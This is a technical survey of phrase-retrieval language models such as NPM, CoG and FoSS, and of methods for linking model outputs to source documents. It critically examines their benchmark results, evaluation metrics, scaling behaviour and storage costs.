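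DensePhrases uses the same kind of phrase vectors as NPM and scores far higher on Natural Questions, so NPM's low score there is not a limit of phrase retrieval itself. The training of DensePhrases, unlike that of NPM, included questions with their answers.

The averaging on T-REx and Google-RE favours NPM. The original test contains only answers that BERT treats as one token, which are mostly common names. To offset this, Min and colleagues gave equal weight to answers of one, two, three, and four or more tokens, so answers longer than one token make up three quarters of the score. This is a sensible way to test rare names, but it doesn't give the average over the facts as collected.

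NPM has an advantage on rare names. Min and colleagues judged a name's rarity by how many pieces, or tokens, the tokenizer splits it into. NPM's lead over GPT-3 grows with that number. In the test with two editions of Wikipedia, T5 with passages keeps up with NPM on names that are a single token but falls behind on names of two or more.

Some questions contain their answers, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. Without these questions, NPM's T-REx score drops to 29.0, and GPT-3 with passages moves slightly ahead at 31.6. NPM may have answered some of them by matching the shared word. On Google-RE, NPM keeps a clear lead without these questions, scoring 23.0 to 16.6 for the next best model.

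### Names in other scripts

NPM's clearest advantage is in translating names out of English, for example giving the Korean name of Banpo Bridge. It gets 52.4 percent right on average across 15 languages, although it was trained on English text. OPT-13B gets 1.0 percent, or 24.6 percent when given passages. mT5 XL, a larger model trained on 101 languages, gets 56.6 percent when given passages.

This translation task mainly tests retrieval. Min and colleagues used a program to collect the answers from the first paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, and English Wikipedia is also NPM's corpus. NPM has to find the foreign name in the article and copy it, which takes no knowledge of Korean.

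A model still has to find the passage and copy the name correctly. To separate these steps, Min and colleagues gave every model a passage that contained the answer. NPM's score rose to 65.4 percent and OPT-13B's only to 33.0, so the ordinary model failed about two times out of three even with the right name in its prompt. The Korean name of the bridge has four characters but takes 12 tokens, and a model that writes token by token has to get all 12 right.

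NPM's advantage over OPT-13B seems to depend on the alphabet. Min and colleagues describe all 15 languages as non-Latin, but Czech, Polish and Turkish use the Latin alphabet. On those three, NPM averages 33.0 percent and OPT-13B with passages averages 43.7. On the other twelve, NPM averages 57.3 and OPT-13B averages 19.8.

### How to score free text

A question has a right answer, but a paragraph can continue in many good ways. Researchers often fall back on a model's perplexity on human-written text. For a text of $n$ tokens, this is

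$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr)$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $x_i$. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

Lan and colleagues left this comparison out because CoG does not assign probabilities to a fixed list of next tokens. If CoG gives the phrase "New York City" a probability of 0.3 and the token "New" 0.2, it will write "New" next at least half the time, even though the token's probability is only 0.2. A perplexity based on such token probabilities would make CoG look worse than it is. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to build the text would avoid this, but Lan and colleagues don't report such a figure.

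Even a fair comparison might not have shown which model writes better. kNN-LM lowers perplexity on WikiText-103, but *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) compared texts written with and without its datastore and found no improvement.

Lan and colleagues measured how well another model, GPT-2 large, predicts the finished texts. The human texts have a perplexity of 18.64. With sampling, CoG's texts have a perplexity of 27.24 and the ordinary model's texts 37.11. With greedy search, CoG's texts have a perplexity of 10.41 and the ordinary model's texts 3.26. CoG is closer to the human value with both methods.

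That is a mildly good sign, but this kind of perplexity is easy to fool. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, strung together random picks from the ten most common four-token sequences in WikiText-103. GPT-2 large gave this nonsense a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, explain why such failures occur. Leaving text length aside, the quantity behind the score splits into two parts:

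$$H(p_{\text{gen}}) + \text{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part measures how varied the generated texts are, and the second measures how far their distribution is from the judging model's. The formula does not include human text, and a system can lower its score just by becoming less varied.

MAUVE compares generated text with human text. A network turns each text into one vector, and a program groups the human and generated texts together into clusters. The score is high if both kinds of text are spread across the clusters in similar proportions. *MAUVE* (2021), the paper that introduced the score, reports that it correlates with human judgments.

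The default version of MAUVE depends mostly on how a text ends. When He and colleagues replaced ten tokens with random ones at the end of human-written paragraphs of about 256 tokens, the score fell from 0.961 to 0.005. The same change lowered it only to 0.898 in the middle and to 0.949 at the start. Lan and colleagues use this version, with vectors from GPT-2 large, so a bad join between two copied phrases halfway through a text would hardly lower CoG's score.

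MAUVE scores also change with the number of texts and clusters, and Kornhardt and colleagues found that they had not stabilized even with 5,000 texts. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Lan and colleagues' scores are in the twenties and Cao and colleagues' go up to 81.58, but the two groups used different test texts and prompt lengths. Lan and colleagues set MAUVE's scaling factor to 2.0 and Cao and colleagues don't report theirs, so that may have differed too.

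### CoG's lead shrinks in a second test

In 2023, Lan and colleagues reported a MAUVE score of 26.14 for CoG and 23.43 for a fine-tuned GPT-2, both with sampling. A year later, Liu and colleagues reran both models on the same set of Wikipedia articles.

| MAUVE | GPT-2, greedy | CoG, greedy | GPT-2, sampling | CoG, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test (2023) | 19.87 | 26.01 | 23.43 | 26.14 |
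| Second test (2024) | 20.47 | 21.61 | 25.05 | 25.96 |

CoG still scores higher than GPT-2 in the second test, but its lead falls from 6.14 to 1.14 points with greedy search and from 2.71 to 0.91 with sampling. GPT-2's score with sampling differs by 1.62 points between the two tests, more than CoG's remaining lead. On legal text, CoG falls behind the fine-tuned GPT-2 in the second test, scoring 24.45 to GPT-2's 25.12 with sampling.

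Liu and colleagues also tried a much simpler method than retrieval, adding the 10,000 most common two-token sequences to GPT-2's fixed vocabulary. In the same test, this model scored 24.74 with greedy search, well above CoG, and 25.66 with sampling, just below CoG. It has no corpus to retrieve from and can't cite a source. Part of CoG's gain may therefore come from writing in longer units rather than from retrieving them.

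Less repetition may account for some of the gain with greedy search. The usual diversity score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are not repeats. For GPT-2, these shares are 56, 61 and 65 percent, so its diversity is about 22 percent, compared with 43 percent for CoG. With sampling, which produces far less repetition, CoG is slightly less diverse than GPT-2, at 89 percent compared with 93 percent.

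Human graders preferred CoG's text for 48 of 100 prompts and GPT-2's for 28, with no preference for the other 24. Two equally good models would produce a gap that wide about three times in a hundred, so this is fairly good evidence that graders prefer CoG's text. Lan and colleagues don't say whether the texts came from greedy search or sampling, which matters because GPT-2 does much worse with greedy search. The graders judged fluency and informativeness but were not asked to check facts.

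Liu and colleagues' own model did better still with human judges, who preferred it to CoG in 53 of 100 cases and preferred CoG in 25. The model has no separate vector for each occurrence of a phrase, so such vectors evidently aren't necessary for producing text that people like.

### Multiple-choice questions close to chance

Cao and colleagues tested knowledge as well as writing. On four of their five question sets, guessing among four options is right about 25 percent of the time. The fifth, TruthfulQA, has a varying number of options, so its chance level differs.

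| Correct answers in percent | GPT-2, untuned | GPT-2, fine-tuned | CoG | Cao and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 30.27 | 29.73 | 34.11 | 34.27 |
| OpenbookQA | 22.67 | 23.47 | 35.47 | 36.27 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.52 | 23.92 | 27.24 | 28.27 |
| MedMCQA | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.07 | 29.44 |
| Med-USMILE | 24.89 | 24.19 | 25.07 | 25.69 |

Only OpenbookQA shows a large gain, and 36 percent is still a low accuracy for elementary science. The model is a few points above chance on ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA, and at chance on Med-USMILE.

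Cao and colleagues removed every question whose answers were all single words, so that phrases could make a difference. The published OpenbookQA scores all fit a set of 375 questions, which suggests that a quarter of the original 500 were removed. That would mean the model got 136 right and fine-tuned GPT-2 got 88. If phrases made no difference on the removed questions, the gap on the full set would be 9.6 points instead of 12.8.

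GPT-2's score on OpenbookQA is also suspiciously low, slightly below what guessing would get. The scoring method may be the cause, because Cao and colleagues pick the option with the highest probability and describe no correction for wording that is likely regardless of the question. In Min and colleagues' classification tests, PMI, which makes this correction, raised GPT-2's average from 57.5 to 68.3 without changing the model. GPT-2 would have been a stronger baseline here with corrected scoring.

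The two copying models differ by only three questions on OpenbookQA, and CoG is at most about one point behind on any of the five sets. Searching the whole phrase table directly therefore adds little on these tests beyond what CoG gets from its document search.

### A baseline full of reference lists

For free text, Cao and colleagues report that their model raised MAUVE from 42.61, the score of fine-tuned GPT-2, to 81.58. GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored 69.68, so the gain over the better baseline is 11.9 points.

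Fine-tuning apparently taught GPT-2 to add headings such as "References" and "External Links", which appeared in 26.77 percent of its outputs. Cao and colleagues trace them to the way Wikipedia articles end. Without those outputs, GPT-2's MAUVE score rises to 60.23. If they used MAUVE's default vectors, the lower original score makes sense, because a reference list is likely to come near the end of a text, where that version of MAUVE is most sensitive.

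Human raters scored 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 4. The two versions of GPT-2 are 27 MAUVE points apart, but their human ratings differ by only 0.04 for coherence and 0.05 for informativeness. Fine-tuning did lower the grammar rating, from 3.00 to 2.79.

The same ratings are the best evidence for Cao and colleagues' model. It scores 2.70 for coherence and 2.67 for informativeness, while untuned GPT-2 scores 2.33 and 2.35. The two models score almost the same on fluency and grammar. So the raters noticed a difference in content, though Cao and colleagues don't report how much the individual ratings varied.

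CoG scored 52.27 on MAUVE in this comparison, well below untuned GPT-2. Cao and colleagues found that it often wrote similar, meaningless sentences, and its diversity was only 55.04. Its diversity was much higher in earlier tests with sampling, at 89 in Lan and colleagues' test and 92.5 in Liu and colleagues'. CoG seems to have been run with greedy search here, or to have handled the new test texts badly.

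### Which gaps come from size

GPT-3's scores at different sizes help separate the effect of size from that of design. On TriviaQA, it scored 5.2 percent with 2.7 billion parameters, 12.4 with 6.7 billion, 25.5 with 13 billion and 49.0 with 175 billion. NPM scored 32.2 percent, so its corpus makes up for many parameters on this test, but a large enough model still scores higher.

On Google-RE, model size hardly helped, and the largest GPT-3 scored only 1.1. Adding passages to the prompt helped much more, so access to text explains a good part of NPM's lead. Copying the answer whole may explain some of the rest.

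NPM's advantage in other scripts comes from its design, at least among models trained mainly on English. When OPT was given passages, doubling its size from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters raised its translation score only from 22.3 to 24.6. But a model doesn't have to copy phrases to write Korean names correctly. mT5 XL had already passed NPM in 2022 through a combination of size, passages and training on many languages.

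In Liu and colleagues' test, MAUVE scores hardly changed with model size. With greedy search, TinyLlama scored 20.64 and GPT-2, which has about a ninth of the parameters, scored 20.47. CoG's two networks together have twice as many parameters as GPT-2, but this result makes it unlikely that the extra size explains CoG's lead. It also makes MAUVE a poor guide to whether a copying model could replace a larger ordinary one.

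Four labelled examples in the prompt and a correction for biased outputs raised GPT-3's scores to 85.9 percent on news topics and 94.3 percent on SST-2, compared with NPM's 74.5 and 87.2. Min and colleagues did not test this method with NPM.

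## Reasoning, instructions and scale

Prompts that contain examples are hard for a copying model because they look unlike anything in the corpus. Multi-step questions and texts several pages long may also be hard. Few experiments test NPM, CoG or Cao and colleagues' model directly on these tasks, so most of the evidence comes from related systems that add retrieval to an ordinary language model.

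### Examples in the prompt

An ordinary large model can often learn a task from a few solved examples. It might read three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then label a fourth. A copying model has to turn this prompt into a query vector and find corpus text with a similar context. Wikipedia has plenty of text about films but hardly any lists of reviews with one-word labels.

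Li and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval may not improve NEST's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, though they don't claim it does harm. In preliminary experiments, they found that current neural search systems could not make use of such examples, and they suggest rewriting the query before the search. They left examples out of the prompts in their main experiments to match how people use chat models. NEST can still fall back on its chat model, which reads the examples, but NPM has no such fallback.

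Liu and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt when they tested citations with TinyLlama. Their model scored 8.9 on exact match with short runs of words as phrases, 9.9 with grammatical phrases and 8.8 with no phrases, so copying did not lower the score. But each question came with its documents, so the test doesn't show how a worked example affects the search.

### Answers that nobody has written down

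Suppose someone owns three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and a model has to count the instruments. The answer, 11, occurs many times in any large corpus, but each occurrence has a vector shaped by its own passage, which was written about something else, such as a football score or a date.

These models can still reason in principle, because the prefix encoder is an ordinary transformer. It could work out a sum and place the query vector near occurrences of the answer, such as "11". A hybrid could also generate "11" from its vocabulary. Only NPM would be unable to produce a number missing from its corpus, such as the product of two long numbers. A hybrid might, however, score a phrase from a similar-looking passage above the right answer.

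Something similar happened with kNN-LM in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024), which added datastores to three ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The model answered the instrument question correctly without a datastore, but answered 10 when it had one. One of the retrieved neighbours was a 10 from a passage about the completion time of a route, which resembled the question only in that a number had to come next.

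Geng and colleagues built one datastore of 610 million tokens, mostly news and Wikipedia, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. They ran 11 tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. With the news and Wikipedia datastore, scores fell in 27 of 33 comparisons. The average change was a loss of only 0.56 points, but Llama-2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8 to 12.1 percent. With the textbook datastore, it fell to 13.5 percent.

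They conclude that kNN-LM hurts reasoning. The losses are consistent, but most are too small to matter much in practice. It matters more that the datastore brought no clear gain even on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia. This may be because the datastore held only about 140 million tokens of Wikipedia, a small part of the encyclopedia, and so lacked many of the answers.

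The contrast with easier tasks is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Geng and colleagues report that datastores help with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. But for Llama-3 with the news and Wikipedia datastore, the average of the nine scores on such tasks barely changes. The largest gain is 7.1 points, on a test whose scores are all consistent with a set of 56 questions, so the gain amounts to four more correct answers.

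Geng and colleagues built datastores from the tests' own questions and answers, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on OpenbookQA rose from 55.8 to 95.6 percent. The two Wikipedia tests are scored by word overlap with the right answer. Their scores roughly doubled but stayed low, at 46.4 for Natural Questions and 49.9 for HotpotQA. Poor retrieval therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure.

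Some of the remaining errors may come from kNN-LM's fixed mixing weight. Geng and colleagues chose weights between 0.1 and 0.3 for the datastore. If they kept to that range here, the combined prediction could be wrong even when the search was perfect. Suppose the ordinary model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.05, while every neighbour supports the right one. With a weight of 0.3, the right answer gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.34, and the wrong one gets 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.42. CoG doesn't fix the weight of retrieved phrases in advance, because it scores phrases and tokens together in a single softmax.

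A higher weight would not have helped with the ordinary datastore. Geng and colleagues searched for the weight that gave the best predictions of the right answers on OpenbookQA and HotpotQA, and it was close to zero.

### Facts in two different passages

HotpotQA questions combine facts from different articles. In one, the task is to name an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The ordinary model correctly answered Don S. Davis. With the datastore, it answered Michael Shanks because the search had returned only passages about *Stargate*. Like NPM, kNN-LM adds up the neighbours that support the same word, so a name found in passages about both shows would become more likely. But this helps only if the search returns passages about both.

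Li and colleagues tested NEST against the usual method of putting retrieved passages in the prompt. The table shows the gain over the chat model alone, in percentage points. An output counts as right if it contains a correct answer.

| Llama-2-Chat | Natural Questions, NEST | Natural Questions, prompt | HotpotQA, NEST | HotpotQA, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.3 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| 13B | 1.9 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
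| 70B | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 13.0 |

On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, NEST achieves 20 to 45 percent of the gain from putting retrieved passages in the prompt. On HotpotQA, it achieves only 14 to 21 percent. Its gains are smaller even though it searches 40 passages and the prompt contains three. A model with the passages in its prompt can relate them to each other before it writes, whereas NEST compares its query with one position in one passage at a time.

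A copying model might do better if it wrote down the first fact before searching for the second, as ordinary models solve problems by writing out their steps. The papers on NPM, CoG and Cao and colleagues' model do not report testing this. Many of the steps would be specific to the problem, like "3 + 3 + 1 + 4", so the model would have no source to copy them from.

### When a wrong phrase enters the text

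Cao and colleagues argue that a badly chosen phrase disrupts a text more than a badly chosen token because it is longer. An ordinary model can also recover after each token. If it wrongly begins a sentence about Britain's largest supermarket with "Asda", it can still continue with "is smaller than Tesco". A model that copies "Asda is the largest supermarket" in one step can't make that correction.

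The evidence that longer copied phrases do more damage is indirect. Cao and colleagues' model writes best when it copies little, but the threshold that lets in more phrases also lets in less likely ones, so length may not be the cause. A better test would insert wrong phrases of different lengths and measure how well the text recovers.

*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* tests whether kNN-LM's datastore improves the text a model writes. GPT-2 read the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote 150 more, with and without the datastore. The datastore lowered GPT-2's perplexity on human text from 14.8 to 12.6, but raised the MAUVE score of its own text only from 77.3 to 79.3. Three professional editors each compared the same 45 pairs of texts and preferred the one written without the datastore 51 percent of the time. All three agreed on only 17 pairs.

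Perplexity improved although the datastore made 58 percent of the tokens less likely. This is possible because the mixing formula limits how much of its probability a token can lose but hardly limits how much it can gain. With a datastore weight of 0.25, a token that no neighbour supports keeps three quarters of its probability, while a rare name with a probability of 1 percent can rise to nearly 26 percent if all the neighbours support it. A few such gains can outweigh many small losses in the average. But when the model writes text, it also has to produce all the other tokens, including those the datastore made less likely.

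Retrieval also became less reliable as the generated text got longer. The probabilities from the datastore spread over more candidates, and they spread faster than the ordinary model's did. The paper attributes this to the model's own text drifting away from the human-written passages in the datastore. Copying phrases might slow the drift, since people wrote them, but combining them in a new order might speed it up.

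The results for kNN-LM carry over only partly to phrase copying. kNN-LM gives the datastore a fixed weight, so unlike CoG, it can't ignore the datastore where it doesn't help. It also compares contexts using vectors the model learned for predicting words, while NPM and CoG train the comparison itself, as Khandelwal and colleagues suggested. But such training may not be enough. In the same study of free text, TRIME, a relative of kNN-LM trained together with its retrieval, had a MAUVE score of 88.9 without the external datastore and 88.5 with it.

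The failures on questions probably carry over better, because any system that selects text by the similarity of its context can pick a name or number that fits the gap but is the wrong answer.

### Larger models and instruction training

Later hybrids are several times larger than NPM and CoG but still small by the standards of 2026. Liu and colleagues used TinyLlama, and Xue and colleagues used models up to the size of GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters.

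Copying raised MAUVE by 5.2 points with GPT-2 and by 1.9 points with TinyLlama. Model size may not explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights but only a small set of added weights for TinyLlama.

Xue and colleagues report that the text from their model, FoSS, improved with each larger version of GPT-2. They also changed the training so that FoSS learns from a reward for each finished text. Part of the reward comes from an ordinary language model, which rates how likely the text is, and the rest from a second model trained to score human text above FoSS's. FoSS learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward, whichever sequence of phrases and tokens it uses to build the text.

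FoSS scored 31.65 on MAUVE with sampling, compared with 26.14 for CoG. A version trained without phrases still scored 29.61, so most of the lead over CoG comes from the new training. Phrases helped more on legal text, where they raised the score from 28.62 to 32.17.

FoSS wrote better text but did not answer questions better. It scored 24.6 percent on ARC-Challenge and 26.2 percent on OpenbookQA, both close to guessing. CoG scored only 24.3 percent on OpenbookQA in this comparison, against 35.5 percent in Cao and colleagues' test. The large gain that copying seemed to bring on elementary science may therefore depend on the corpus and questions used.

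None of these models had instruction training, which uses examples of requests and good replies to teach a model to do what users ask. Cao and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and list such training as future work. Instruction training would raise a new version of the labelling problem. If a user asks for a shorter version of a letter, a good reply has no natural source in Wikipedia. The designers would have to decide which parts of the reply the model should learn to copy, and whether the letter counts as part of the corpus.

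NEST comes closest to combining instruction following with copying, because it uses chat models that already follow instructions, but nobody trained them to copy. Its results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, are weak evidence about copying, because on multiple-choice tests NEST only mixes probabilities and never inserts a phrase. The scores barely changed for the 13B and 70B models. The paper reports a rise from 37.2 to 40.7 percent for the 7B model, but the 7B results for NEST alone and for NEST with passages in the prompt appear to be swapped.

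### Can a larger corpus replace a larger model?

Copying from a larger corpus might let a small model perform as well as a big one, because it can look up facts, such as who owns a company, instead of storing them in its weights. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested this idea with 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, although their system puts three retrieved passages in the prompt and does not copy phrases. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-2 7B.

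| | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7B model already beat the 13B version without retrieval on the first two tests. Building the datastore also takes much less compute than training on the same text, because it requires one pass through a 177-million-parameter encoder, while training requires a forward and a backward pass through a much larger model.

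The gains were smaller on MMLU and MedQA, where adding the datastore never made a smaller model outperform a larger one. Shao and colleagues also compared Pythia, a family of weaker models, with the better-trained OLMo models. With retrieval and the same amount of compute, the two families did about equally well on simple factual questions. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia scored close to chance even with 12 billion parameters, while OLMo benefited from the retrieved passages. A large corpus can make up for missing facts, but the model still has to reason with what it retrieves. Shao and colleagues did not test mathematics or long texts.

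Phrase copying also poses a larger engineering problem. Shao and colleagues store one vector for every 256 words, whereas NPM stores one for every token, so NPM would need roughly 300 times as many vectors for the same text.

Copying models may not write better when they have more text to copy from. When Xue and colleagues gave FoSS a much larger Wikipedia corpus, its MAUVE score rose from 31.65 to 33.79 with sampling but fell from 30.78 to 27.88 with greedy search. CoG had shown the same pattern. *Kathleen Writes* (2026) describes a small model without attention that mixes corpus phrases with its own words. Its text got steadily worse when its library of 2 million words was replaced with larger and larger parts of another Wikipedia collection, up to 83 million words. When the libraries were the same size, phrases from the model's own corpus helped, while phrases from the other collection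 did no better than no library.

Such a small and unusual model is weak evidence about larger ones, but kNN-LM also performs worse when its datastore doesn't suit the text. In Geng and colleagues' tests, using the mathematics textbooks as the datastore raised Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 11.33. Shao and colleagues saw less of this problem because their search mostly picked passages from the right field on its own.

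Their method could help show whether adding phrases to a phrase table helps only with facts or also with questions that need reasoning. They searched the full datastore once for each question, kept a long list of results, and dropped results at random to imitate smaller datastores. The same shortcut would work for a copying model on multiple-choice questions, where the text is fixed in advance, and would need little computation.

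## Getting sources from ordinary models by tracing, quoting and citing

Several methods besides phrase copying can link a model's words to documents, and most of them work with an ordinary language model and its fixed vocabulary. This makes the storage and special training that phrase copying needs harder to justify.

### Searching the training text afterwards

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a finished answer and searches the model's training data for pieces of it. The training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is public and contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Searching it takes 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens, on a machine without a GPU.

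The system is this fast because it uses an index called infini-gram. The index works like a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the system looks up where the answer from that word onward would fit in the list. The longest match must be directly above or below that place, so the system doesn't have to try every possible length.

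The index takes 7 bytes per token, according to *Infini-gram* (2024), with 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the sorted list. An index of OLMo's training text therefore takes about 32 TB. Phrase vectors for the same text would take about 8,000 TB at NPM's rate of 1,730 bytes per token.

Nearly every answer contains short matches with the training data, so OLMoTrace shows only a few. It first finds the matches that are not part of a longer one and don't run past the end of a sentence. For each match, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, and it keeps the matches with the lowest products. Five tokens that each make up 1 percent of the text give a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while three tokens that each occur once in a million give 10⁻¹⁸, so the shorter but rarer match ranks ahead. For an answer of 458 tokens, OLMoTrace keeps 23 matches. It then fetches up to ten documents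 for each match, chosen at random if there are more, and ranks them with BM25 by how well they fit the question and the answer.

Many of these documents are only loosely related to the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues had GPT-4o judge them, and it rated the top document relevant in 63.3 percent of cases. Among the top five documents, it rated 55.1 percent relevant.

The OLMoTrace paper also warns against reading a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. In one of its examples, OLMo solved a competition problem that involved counting the ways to choose 4 things out of 10, and the line with the result, 210, appears word for word in its training data. But a model that had learned to do such calculations would write the same line without having seen it. The paper also says it relies on the heuristic that texts with the same wording as the output are likely to have influenced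 it. That may often be right, but OLMoTrace doesn't test it.

Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the right source near the top was 29.7 to 45.3 points below that of a rival method. This is because each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share.

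The ideal way to find out whether a training text influenced an output is to retrain the model without it. Influence functions estimate the result from the model's gradients, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes DABGO, an estimate that takes less computation. It makes two versions of the model, one by gradient ascent and one by gradient descent, and compares their losses on the training texts. The estimates agreed strongly with the results of retraining models from scratch. DABGO gives more direct evidence of influence than a source link does, but it still has to compute losses for every text it ranks.

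### Allowing only strings that exist

An index can also restrict the model while it writes. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2022) introduced SEAL, which checks at each step which tokens follow the current string somewhere in the corpus and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. If the model has written "carbon", and "carbon" appears in the corpus only before "tax", "dioxide" or "atom", the model has to pick one of those three.

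SEAL uses an FM-index, a compressed relative of infini-gram's sorted list. A program can recover the original text from the FM-index alone. For 21 million Wikipedia passages, the index takes up 8.8 GB, about two thirds of the size of the plain text. DPR, the search system that CoG relies on, needs 64.6 GB for the same passages. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) adapted the FM-index to much larger collections. Its software builds the index 18 times faster than the best earlier version and can search it on disk.

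SEAL is a search engine and doesn't write texts for people to read. Its model, a version of BART with about 400 million parameters, reads a question and produces strings of ten tokens. The system returns the passages that contain them, giving extra weight to strings that are likely under the model but rare in the corpus. SEAL's top 100 passages include one with the answer for 86.3 percent of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, about the same as DPR's 86.1 percent.

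Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that the same method could make a model write only strings from a list of trusted sources. But as a string gets longer, fewer places in the corpus contain it. Once only one place is left, the model has to keep copying that document until it is allowed to start a new string. Deciding when to allow this is the problem of phrase boundaries again. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) avoids this by alternating between restricted and free text, so part of the output again has no source.

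A model that checks one token at a time can also begin a phrase that fits and finish it with words that don't. For the question "can you predict earthquakes", SEAL's candidate strings included "Seismic risk in Malta", an article title. SEAL can give such a string a low score afterwards and ignore it, but a model writing a sentence would already have included it. CoG scores the start and end of a phrase together before copying it, which should make this mistake less common.

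The FM-index also contains no information about meaning. It determines which words may come next, and the model's weights choose among them. If a string occurs in fifty documents, the index treats all fifty as equally good sources, whatever they are about. A phrase table can rank them because its vectors depend on context.

Letting SEAL write only strings that occur in the corpus made little difference to its results. When Bevilacqua and colleagues let the model write freely and then threw away the strings that weren't in the corpus, the share of questions with an answer in the top 100 passages fell only from 86.3 to 86.2 percent.

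### Training a model to quote

An ordinary model has already been trained on Wikipedia, usually more than once, and can repeat parts of it from memory. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this more often, using a method they call Quote-Tuning.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of an answer is quotation by taking every run of 25 characters in the answer and calculating the share that also occurs in Wikipedia. An answer of 100 characters has 76 such runs. If 50 consecutive characters come from Wikipedia and nothing else matches, 26 of the runs count, and the score is 34 percent.

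The model then writes several answers to each question. A program picks two of similar length, one scoring clearly higher than the other. Further training on these pairs, which need no human labeling, makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average score on Natural Questions rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent. On questions from a Reddit forum, which were not in the training, it rose from 26.8 to 41.4. A base version of the model that continued Wikipedia articles went from 25.7 to 59.2. Training isn't strictly necessary, because picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the original chat model gave 50.4 on Natural Questions. However, the model then has to write 32 answers for each one it shows.

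When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model named LeBron James, credited him with "4 championships" instead of a number of awards, and in the same sentence listed Bill Russell with 5 MVP awards. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, using the phrase "a record six times" from Wikipedia.

Training slightly reduced the model's capability. Its scores fell by 0.7 points on MMLU, 1.1 on school mathematics, 0.7 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 1.6 on a test of common sense. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 percent, although the model declined to answer a little more often.

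The method doesn't identify the source of a quotation. Zhang and colleagues check for matches with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that shows whether a string is probably in a collection but not where. They leave linking quotations to documents for future work. An index like infini-gram could supply the locations, though many of them would be of little use. For example, the answer about Abdul-Jabbar includes the phrase "is widely considered one of", which is long enough to count as a quotation but could come from an article about almost anybody. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats many short quotations and a few long ones alike.

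The model also generates quotations from its weights, so a given sentence may not be an actual quotation. Readers have to run the check before relying on the exact wording.

### Pointers to supplied documents

Commercial systems already return exact passages from documents that the user provides. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes how this works for Claude. Software splits each document into sentences. The model reads them and writes its answer, adding a pointer in a fixed format wherever it cites something. The software then replaces each pointer with the sentences it refers to, along with the document's name and their position in it.

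The quotation is exact because the software, not the model, copies it. Anthropic guarantees that every citation contains a valid pointer to a supplied document. Quoting this way adds little cost, since the input becomes only slightly longer and users don't pay for the quoted text as output.

The guarantee doesn't cover the answer itself, which the model writes in its own words. A valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. Anthropic also doesn't promise that every claim gets a citation, so developers who use the model to extract values from a document should check that each value has one.

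When it launched the feature, Anthropic (2025) described the citations as references to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses". But a citation that points to a real passage can't establish that the passage influenced the response, since a model can cite a passage for something it already knew, as the experiments with edited passages showed.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) gets exact quotations by a method closer to SEAL's. Its system, FullCite, tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document number or a quotation. Inside a quotation, FullCite allows only tokens that continue the document's text. Without this restriction, models told to quote exactly often got a few tokens wrong. Unlike Claude, the model has to write out the whole quotation, but it can quote less than a sentence.

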